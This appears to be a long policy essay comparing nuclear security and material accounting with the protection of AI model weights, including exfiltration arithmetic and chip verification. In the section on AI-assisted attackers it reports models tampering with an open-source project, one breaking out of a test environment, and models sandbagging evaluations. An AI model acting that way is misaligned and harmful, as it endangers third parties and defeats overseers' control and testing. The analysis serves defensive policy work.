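RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. There is little public evidence to settle these disagreements, because most of the best state attacks are never revealed.

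### Choosing the attacker

Like the design basis threat at a nuclear site, RAND's levels start with a specified type of attacker and work back to the defences needed. The NRC decides which attackers a nuclear plant's owner must defend against, but RAND offers its levels only as information, so each AI company chooses which attackers to defend against.

Anthropic aims to protect its model weights from criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop those attackers yet.

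American nuclear rules also leave defense against enemy states to the government. The reasoning is that an army attacking a nuclear plant would have to fight the US armed forces, and none has ever tried. Foreign hackers attack American companies constantly without leaving home, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 serious operations a year. No American agency has a comparable duty to defend an AI company's servers against them. Leaving states out of the attackers a company must prepare for therefore creates a much bigger gap in AI than in nuclear power.

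Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can stand in for the few specialists who could design a new chemical or biological weapon, or can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. But the company will not commit to SL4 unless other developers do too. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

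An AI developer that spends more on guarding its model weights can fall behind competitors that spend less, so companies face an arms-race problem much as countries do. The owner of an American nuclear plant does not face this problem with other nuclear plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposes the same security requirements on all of them.

### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the security assessments, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. A company at that level can keep out most criminals but remains vulnerable to a capable foreign intelligence service.

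OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Protothema adds that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed attackers and described protecting the most powerful models as a matter of national security. Anthropic also objected to the newspaper's description of the assessments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

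The objection to the exact rating is fair, since an outsider can't see most of the defences that separate SL2 from SL3. But it makes little difference to the main finding, because Anthropic's own risk report had already put state attackers out of scope. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that even SL3 would be "well below" what it takes to stop China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser whom RAND had consulted for its 2024 study, thought the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to.

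Progress has been slow by industry standards. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. A month earlier, the consultancy Gladstone AI had reported two weaknesses at OpenAI that could let a state steal weights. A former OpenAI researcher said that staff had posted one of them on an internal Slack channel, where it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated.

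SL3 is within reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks it down into 262 controls against 31 of the most likely methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, and thinks a company could put them in place within six to twelve months. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford that. The inconvenience to researchers is a bigger burden than the expense, because they would have to wait for approvals and give up direct access to files they use.

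Anthropic's risk report lists ten of its security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Administrators of its cloud systems must log in again every hour. The public version of the report blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

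### How long the file takes to leave

Walls and vault doors delay a thief until guards arrive. A data centre can create a similar delay by limiting how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte file contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit (10^6 bits) per second.

At a nuclear site, delay helps only after an alarm has sounded. A cap on outgoing data also makes an alarm more likely, because the thief has to spend longer sending the data. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 5 per cent chance each day that the company's monitoring will detect the theft.

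| Speed limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Chance of noticing before it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.5% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 38% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 99% |

The cap is much less effective against an intruder who is very good at hiding. If the daily chance of noticing is 0.1 per cent, the company has only a 9 per cent chance of catching the theft within 93 days. This is a realistic worry, since RAND reports that most intrusions by states and other highly skilled groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, though this usually lowers the model's quality. Shrinking the file to a quarter of its size would cut the 93 days to about 23.

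Anthropic capped outgoing bandwidth in May 2025 as part of a package of security measures aimed at non-state thieves. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Some arithmetic shows why they could disagree. Suppose a million people are reading a model's answers at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. The answers then take up 1.6 gigabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data would block almost all of them. A limit of 1.6 gigabits per second would let the service run, but a terabyte could leave in about 83 minutes. A thief who used only 1 per cent of that capacity to avoid standing out could still take a terabyte in less than six days.

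The company could instead cap each group of chips that holds a copy of the model. A group that serves 1,000 people sends out 1.6 megabits per second, so a limit of 2 megabits per second would not affect users, and a thief would need 46 days to copy the file through one group. But the service needs 1,000 of these groups, and a thief who took over the system that manages them could copy a different thousandth of the file from each and have all of it in 67 minutes. The cap therefore helps mainly against an intruder who has broken into only a few machines.

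These figures are for text. A one-megabyte image takes up as much capacity as 250,000 tokens, so a service that generates images or video needs much looser limits.

No cap on the rate of outgoing data would prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the rival collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and its model clearly improves at high-risk tasks such as coding or hacking. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, 10,000 would total one gigabyte, which would take only 2.2 hours to send at 1 megabit per second and would look like ordinary use. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that distillation gets round the defences companies have built to protect their weights. But a distilled model is often weaker than the original, so rivals still have a reason to steal the weights.

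### Attackers who use AI

RAND put attackers on a single scale of money, staff and skill because the three usually go together. AI is making skill much easier to get. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's newest models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The result means that finding a way through a complicated network no longer takes a team of experts. It does not show that the models could break into a well-defended AI company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network.

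In a July 2026 test, the institute removed the usual safeguards from several models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, gave them internet access and ran one hacking challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which other programmers might then have used in their own software. It picked the wrong project, created accounts through a network that hides a user's location, and concealed the code inside a genuine bug fix. It then used another of its accounts to fake an approval of the change. RAND's list of attack methods includes this kind of tampering with code that a company borrows from elsewhere.

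Criminals are benefiting too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers hackers the company caught misusing its models up to August, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The hackers were using Anthropic's weaker models, and the company found no malicious activity on its strongest ones.

For a company planning its defences, the line between SL3 and SL4 is now less clear, because a criminal group with a good AI model may be able to do some of what RAND thought in 2024 only intelligence agencies could do. The group can also make more attempts, which used to take a lot of skilled labour. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and a method that works 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.

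AI helps attackers least with methods that require someone on site, such as planting a device in a server room. This limit benefits nuclear sites more than AI companies, because a thief has to physically enter a nuclear site, while AI companies keep their weights on servers that handle requests from the internet.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In *AI Security Policy*, a July 2026 working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla judges that attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time. In its risk report, Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than defences. The NRC began assuming stronger attackers after September 2001, and AI companies may have to revise their own assumptions about attackers with every new generation of models.

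The attacker could also be one of the company's own models. Developers use AI agents in their research, on networks close to the weights. Gladstone AI describes a test in which an OpenAI model had to retrieve a string of text from a program, but a bug kept the program from starting. Without being told to, the model searched the network, found a flaw in the machine it was running on, and used it to break out of the test environment and fetch the text. Thiergart thinks companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider. A cap on outgoing data helps because it works the same way whether a hacker, an employee or a model is sending the file.

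### Data centres built to resist states

In 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, that describes how AI data centres work and where their security falls short. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the threats it covers include disloyal insiders, distillation, tampered components and customers who share the same machines. The draft also warns about training one model across several sites, because attackers can intercept data on the public networks between them. It recommends confidential computing, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval before a new model goes into service.

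NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September. The draft is voluntary for private companies. The NIST catalogue behind RAND's 262 controls is also guidance for most companies, but federal contractors have to follow it, and the law firm expects something similar to happen with the draft.

NIST leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling equipment, supply chain and staff to a related project. A nuclear regulator would probably start with those, and they are weak points in AI too. According to Gladstone AI, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more, and China makes most or all of many critical components. Such an attack would be sabotage rather than theft, but fences and inspections help against both.

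The SL5 Task Force, led by Thiergart and Phil Reiner, wants American AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5, the hardest security level, by 2028. In May 2025 it had about 40 members from across the industry. Thiergart says that much of the government's method for guarding secrets would not suit these companies, because many of their engineers are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and few researchers would move to a compound in the desert. The task force is therefore looking for ways to make up for the measures companies can't adopt, such as making their systems radically simpler, since every extra program is another possible way in.

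The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls. It starts with facilities, hardware and staff because buildings and chips take years to plan, and it aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In 2025, Thiergart was unsure whether a company could offer a model to users at all under such conditions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that a limited version is now possible with proven technology. The design divides a data centre into strictly separate zones connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. An intruder who sends commands through a diode cannot receive anything back through it. The model's answers still need a way out, but designers can keep that route very simple and prove mathematically that its critical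 parts behave as intended.

RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, not as a replacement for ordinary data centres. Its fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would be unworkable for a company that updates its products every few weeks. Nobody has yet published the results of test attacks on a finished version, so the claim that it would withstand a leading state rests on engineering arguments.

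### Whether anyone can keep out a state

Some people think these measures are futile against a determined state, because an attacker needs to find only one route that the defenders failed to close. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Iran heavily protected its enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet computer worm, an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. If governments can't keep other governments out, a company with impatient engineers and competitors a few months behind seems unlikely to manage it.

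Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts most of the pessimists' argument in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but thinks it proves less than they believe. He would concentrate on protecting the weights of the few most important models rather than every research idea and product plan. The weight files are huge, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even among a company's researchers. A company could therefore keep them in a vault that lets questions in and answers out, but only in approved types of message and up to a daily volume. Anything unusual would prompt a review, and moving the weights would require several people's consent. The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than training a new one.

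Brundage cites two precedents for protecting something that must also stay usable. Nuclear weapons must be ready for use at short notice, yet nobody has stolen one and attacked a city with it. Companies also routinely protect the secret keys that underpin secure internet connections, although billions of people rely on those keys every day.

Nuclear security is a weaker precedent for guarding model weights than it seems, because few people capable of stealing a bomb have tried, and bombs are not stored on computers that respond to the public. Cryptographic keys are a closer match. Their owners keep them in devices that can use a key without revealing it, and RAND has recommended developing similar devices for AI. But a device for keys only has to do a small calculation occasionally, while one for AI would have to contain thousands of chips running all day.

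Brundage's cost comparison also fits some thieves better than others. A company would not spend $3 billion stealing a model that it could train for $1 billion. But a government might if it couldn't buy enough chips to train the model, and it would also value the months it saved.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material stolen today would still be usable in a bomb many centuries from now. A model, by contrast, loses much of its commercial and military value once rivals have better ones, perhaps within a year. Delaying a thief by nine months may therefore protect most of a company's lead, even if the thief eventually succeeds. Delay protects the public less well, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a better one comes out.

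The pessimists are probably right about today's companies, since neither the leaked ratings nor Anthropic's own risk report suggests that they could stop a leading intelligence service. Brundage has the better argument about what engineers could build, and RAND's new design supports it. But his plan depends on picking out a few models for special protection, which is difficult when a restricted model and a public one have identical weights, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do. The difference between them is in the filters around Fable 5, the public version. If Anthropic put Mythos 5 in a vault, it would have to serve its paying customers from the vault too.

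## Counting what is held: nuclear accounting and its AI counterparts

Guards and vaults can fail without anybody noticing, especially if the thief works at the site. Nuclear operators therefore also keep accounts, and regularly check that the plutonium or uranium they measure matches their records. National regulators use these accounts to look for theft, and the IAEA uses them to look for cheating by governments.

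### The material balance

An operator records everything that enters or leaves a plant. Usually once a year, it also measures everything inside. It then calculates:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 590 at the end. It should have 600, so 10 kilograms are unaccounted for. If it found more than 600, the difference would be negative and the plant would seem to have gained material.

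According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the difference between the amount on record and the amount found should be zero for material kept in separate, identifiable items, such as reactor fuel assemblies. Staff can count these items, and any difference needs investigating. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, the difference is almost never zero, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the equipment. The glossary puts the expected error at 0.2 per cent for a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, and 25 per cent for a waste store.

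The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium that would need further enrichment. These figures allow for waste during manufacturing, so they differ from critical masses.

The IAEA aims to detect such a loss within a month if the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor. It allows three months for material in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. It estimates that a skilled and prepared team could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. A plant that balances its material accounts once a year could discover the loss many months too late.

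### Measurement error at a large plant

Small losses are also hard to detect. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the balance has a typical error of 1 per cent, that error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The operator has to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. The table assumes errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, so about two-thirds of results fall within 80 kilograms of the true amount.

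| When the alarm sounds | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg | Chance of noticing a loss of 263 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of 132 kg or more | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| Shortfall of 80 kg or more | 16% | 18% | 99% |
| Any shortfall | 50% | 54% | Over 99% |
| Always, unless the plant seems to have gained over 124 kg | 94% | 95% | Over 99% |

If the alarm is set to have a 5 per cent chance of going off falsely, stealing enough plutonium for a bomb barely raises the chance that it goes off. A thief would have to take about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of being detected. That is 3.29 times the typical error. Half of that amount is needed to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the other half to keep the chance of missing the theft at 5 per cent.

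*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller of MIT that reached nearly the same result. Miller's figure for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. That figure implies about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, slightly less than in the example above.

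Miller's result embarrassed the IAEA, whose advisers had recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting one significant quantity, with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms. For a time the agency used a looser goal, based on what its instruments could detect. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object that this lowered the standard to fit the instruments. The IAEA later dropped the looser goal, and Lyman suspects that dropping it may have hidden the weakness.

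Lyman would also accept more false alarms, as airports have done since September 2001. Kuperman's paper, which Lyman co-wrote, warns that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch them off. At a plant with an 80-kilogram error, raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 16 per cent would increase the chance of noticing the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium only from 6 to 18 per cent.

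### Counting every week

More frequent counts help against a thief who takes everything at once. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the same plant handles 160 kilograms a week, so a 1 per cent error is only 1.6 kilograms. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 5.3 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly counts, but taking a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. The practical alternative, near-real-time accountancy, uses instruments and estimates to work out how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs.

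A thief could take 160 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error, and have 8 kilograms after 50 weeks. The operator can look for this by adding up the weekly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kilograms. The smallest loss the operator would notice 95 per cent of the time is then 37 kilograms. But if a badly calibrated instrument is wrong by 1 per cent in the same direction every week, the errors do not cancel, and the error for the year is 80 kilograms again.

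Kikuchi (2017) argues in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* that every accounting system should include a timely numerical test for slow theft by insiders. Such a test needs accurate instruments, and as of 2014 Kuperman and colleagues had found no improvement on the 1 per cent error that Miller used in 1990.

### Discrepancies at Tokai and Sellafield

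Large discrepancies have occurred in practice. In January 2003, Japan admitted that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium in the used fuel it received than the fuel should have contained. The shortfall had built up since 1977 and came to about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later, Japan said that 106 kilograms were in liquid waste, 12 were in discarded fuel casings and 29 had decayed into another element, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the plutonium in the waste so precisely.

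At a fuel factory on the same site, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and 69 kilograms were unaccounted for by 1994. The factory's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, so it couldn't rule out the theft of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and recover the powder. The operator refused until a campaign group revealed the problem. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kilograms were still missing, which could have been more than one significant quantity.

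In February 2005, an audit of the British site at Sellafield found 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator replied that the accounting at its Thorp reprocessing plant was the most advanced in the world. Three months later, the public learned that a broken pipe at Thorp had leaked about 190 kilograms of dissolved plutonium inside the plant. The leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, although the pipe fed one of the tanks where staff measured incoming material. But the accountants noticed it first, while several safety instruments were not working.

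Lyman reports no theft in any of these cases. Thorp shows that accounting can catch a very large loss that other systems miss, though not quickly. The Tokai cases show that confirming an innocent explanation can take a long time, and a government that was diverting plutonium could use the same explanations to gain time.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

The IAEA makes up for some of the measurement error with seals and cameras. Inspectors who find an intact seal on a container can reuse the old measurement of its contents without adding new error. The most advanced seals contain a battery-powered circuit that records every opening and closing. Cameras watch places such as storage ponds, and radiation detectors count fuel as it leaves some reactors. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that seals and cameras can't cover all the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks in a reprocessing plant, where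 measurement is hardest.

Inspectors also take their own measurements, because an operator who wants to hide a theft can falsify the records, put dummy items in place of real ones or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Measuring everything would take too long, so they choose a random sample using this formula:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of containers, *β* is the chance inspectors will accept of missing a theft, and *D* is the number of containers a thief would have to tamper with. Suppose a store holds 200 drums with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms could empty four drums. Inspectors would have to check 106 drums for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. If the thief instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 drums, a sample of eight is enough, but the inspectors must be able to detect that a drum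 is 5 per cent short.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

All of these methods are meant to detect missing material, but someone who steals a model's weights copies the file and leaves the original in place. Suppose an AI company starts the month with five copies of a model, makes two more, deletes one and finds six at the end. The count balances, and it would still balance if a foreign intelligence service had taken a copy during the month.

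If a thief copied a company's model weights, the company's inventory would show no loss, even if it counted its files perfectly. A short digital fingerprint, calculated from the whole file, shows whether a copy is identical to the original. This is useful against sabotage, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but it can't reveal a theft that leaves the original file unchanged.

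Legitimate copies are also hard to count, because a busy service keeps loading the weights onto groups of chips and clearing them as demand rises and falls. The company cannot count copies that are outside its systems. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that people can already run compressed models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. A frontier model needs more hardware than that, but a government could supply it.

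The company can still count attempts to reach the weights. To steal them, somebody has to read the file and get the data out of the building. The company can log every program and person that opens the file. It can also calculate how much outgoing traffic its answers to customers should have produced and compare that with the traffic it measured.

Comparing a company's actual traffic with its predicted traffic is closer to nuclear accounting than counting files is, and it has the same weakness. If the company can predict its traffic only to within 1 per cent, a thief can take data within that margin without being noticed, just as under a loose bandwidth cap. But computers count data much more accurately than chemists measure plutonium in sludge, so a company has more room to reduce its error than a reprocessing plant does.

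An intruder who controls a server may also be able to edit its logs, much as a dishonest nuclear operator can falsify records. The IAEA checks operators' records against its own measurements. An AI company could similarly keep its logs where the server's administrators can't change them and measure outgoing traffic with separate equipment.

### Counting chips

AI chips are much better suited to accounting. They are separate items with serial numbers, so the difference between the records and the count should be zero. The IAEA's sampling formula also works well for them, because nobody can train a frontier model with a few chips.

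If a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, inspectors need to check 300 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. For the same chance, they would need to check about 3,000 if 100 were missing, and nearly 26,000 if ten were missing. This assumes that they can tell a genuine chip from a dummy on the spot.

Establishing the opening stock is a bigger problem. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 each. A register started today would begin with that uncertainty, even if officials recorded every later sale accurately.

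The IAEA matches each country's report of a nuclear material shipment with the recipient's report of its arrival. Chip exports need a similar check, because the seller's paperwork is not enough. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping documents to hide the chips' destination.

### Counting power and training runs

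Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling how chips are used. The table gives its readiness ratings for five ways of monitoring use.

| What to monitor | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Available now | Miss privately owned data centres and customers who divide work between companies |
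| Electricity use | Available now as a rough guide | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Patterns of activity that suggest training | Available now where customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work |
| Customers' identity and purpose | Needs some engineering | A customer refused by one company can go to others |
| Operations counted by the chip itself | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

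A site's electricity use shows roughly how much computing it does. A data centre that draws 25 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100s, uses 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.6 per cent of that, so an inspector whose estimate of the site's electricity use was off by 1 per cent could easily miss a similar run. A frontier training run would be far easier to detect, but power use alone would not show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate. Infrared images can also help find undeclared data centres.

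Software that recognises training from patterns of activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests on ten kinds of model, but it may still produce too many false alarms. Suppose one job in 100 is a training run, and the software misses 5 per cent of training runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other jobs. Of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

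Chips that count their own operations would give a more direct measurement. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but they were designed to find faults and can be tampered with through the chip's firmware. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, with an allowance that falls as the chip works. With under 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip.

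The EU already places extra duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, but it relies on the developers' own figures. Nuclear inspectors take their own measurements to check an operator's records.

### Baker's study of nuclear verification

Governments that signed an AI treaty would need to check each other's figures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments have done this under three kinds of nuclear weapons agreement. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons rely on declared stocks, inspections and tips from intelligence agencies. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have used satellites and, in some cases, declarations and inspections of each other's weapons. Test bans rely on a network of about 300 stations that detect explosions and sample the air.

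Baker found that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though earlier, weaker systems failed. The IAEA's original inspections focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

The good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because undetected violations would not appear in it. Baker also counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three, a system that caught only 37 per cent of violations would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all of them.

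Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI training could be about as hard as verifying nuclear agreements was. This holds only if the training needs thousands of specialised chips and ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules. Engineers would first have to develop a secure and affordable way to check what chips have done without exposing a company's data or code. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they moved on to long-range ones.

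Secrecy is an obvious objection to inspecting AI. In 2004, Brazil put walls and coverings around parts of its enrichment plant to keep IAEA inspectors from seeing its technology, though the two sides reached an agreement later that year. AI companies would probably be at least as protective of their code. Baker answers that nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy sites are, and that the superpowers even disclosed their nuclear weapons bases. Baker's rough calculations also suggest that inspecting data centres would be no more expensive or disruptive than the nuclear inspections governments already accept.

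*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published three years after Baker's study, finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that chips that enforce such rules would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. If work had started when the paper came out, that point would be reached between late 2031 and 2034, by which time a few companies may no longer dominate chipmaking. The paper suggests making the task easier by aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with.

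Even an exact count of operations would miss some dangerous changes, because they take too little computing power for any limit to catch. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Recent models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that full access to the weights and training logs doesn't solve this. This matters for one of Baker's example rules, under which developers would stop training a model once its hacking ability reached a set level on a test. A model that recognised the test could deliberately score low, whereas plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. A limit on chips or operations avoids the problem because inspectors can enforce it without understanding the model,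 but it controls the model's abilities only indirectly.

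## Insiders, spies and secrets

Alarms, guards and material accounting all depend on people who know how they work, and any of those people could help a thief. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan reported that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances investigators have established. In the other known cases, loose material such as powder was taken without anyone noticing, so insiders were probably involved in those too.

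An outsider has to get past the sensors, the vault and the guards, while an employee with a badge can walk past the sensors and open the vault as part of the job. The employee also has no reason to hurry, because no alarm has called the guards.

Insiders can also choose when to act. In the 2000s Bunn visited a Russian institute that had two radiation detectors outside its vault, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off for the day, and everyone who worked there knew they did this.

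### Leonid Smirnov, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. He weighed out highly enriched uranium for research teams and kept records of it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, prices rose much faster than his pay. Between May and September 1992 he stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium, a little at a time, when his colleagues were out of the room.

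In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp counts 25 to 30 separate thefts by Smirnov. The plant accepted a loss of up to 3 per cent of its uranium as unavoidable, and Smirnov took about 1 per cent, so the accounts looked normal.

Smirnov said in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong), that nobody had suspected him because the idea of stealing uranium had never occurred to his colleagues. He hoped to make about $500, two years' salary, and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove. He never found a buyer. Police searched his bag at a railway station because he was standing with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries. A court gave him three years' probation.

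The uranium Smirnov stole contained about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over a twentieth of the amount the IAEA considers significant for a bomb. But the plant's own checks never caught him, so no one can tell from its records whether anyone else was stealing too.

### Doel, 2014

On 5 August 2014 the Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp shut down automatically. Somebody had opened a valve meant for draining the steam turbine's lubricating oil in case of fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, which gave an estimated repair cost of 30 million euros. The valve was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but Belgium lost the reactor for four and a half months.

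No camera covered the valve, and the badge system was poor. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators blamed an employee or subcontractor who had a legitimate reason to be in the area. They also considered terrorism, and closed the inquiry after seven years without charging anyone. The plant began requiring at least two people to enter sensitive areas together only after the sabotage.

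Smirnov was a thief with an obvious motive, but the Doel saboteur may not have wanted anything that could be sold. A search at the gate might have caught Smirnov, but it would not have stopped the Doel saboteur, who only had to turn a valve.

### Lessons from banks, armies and spy agencies

Reactor operators routinely tell one another about accidents, but there is no comparable exchange about security failures. Bunn and Sagan therefore also studied banks, armies, intelligence agencies and drug makers, and drew ten lessons from their mistakes. Most of the lessons are warnings against beliefs that managers like to hold.

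Carefully chosen staff are not always loyal. In 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons, and two of the bodyguards killed her.

Background checks are less reliable than managers assume. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. A check at hiring also can't show how someone will behave years later, or under threat. Two managers had to open the vault together at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, but in 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and stole £26 million.

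Colleagues often notice warning signs and don't report them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power stations between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and spoke of a coming holy war, and apparently none of them reported it. In 2010 Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. One study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems found that 97 per cent had already worried a colleague or supervisor. In 92 per cent of cases, the sabotage followed an event such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

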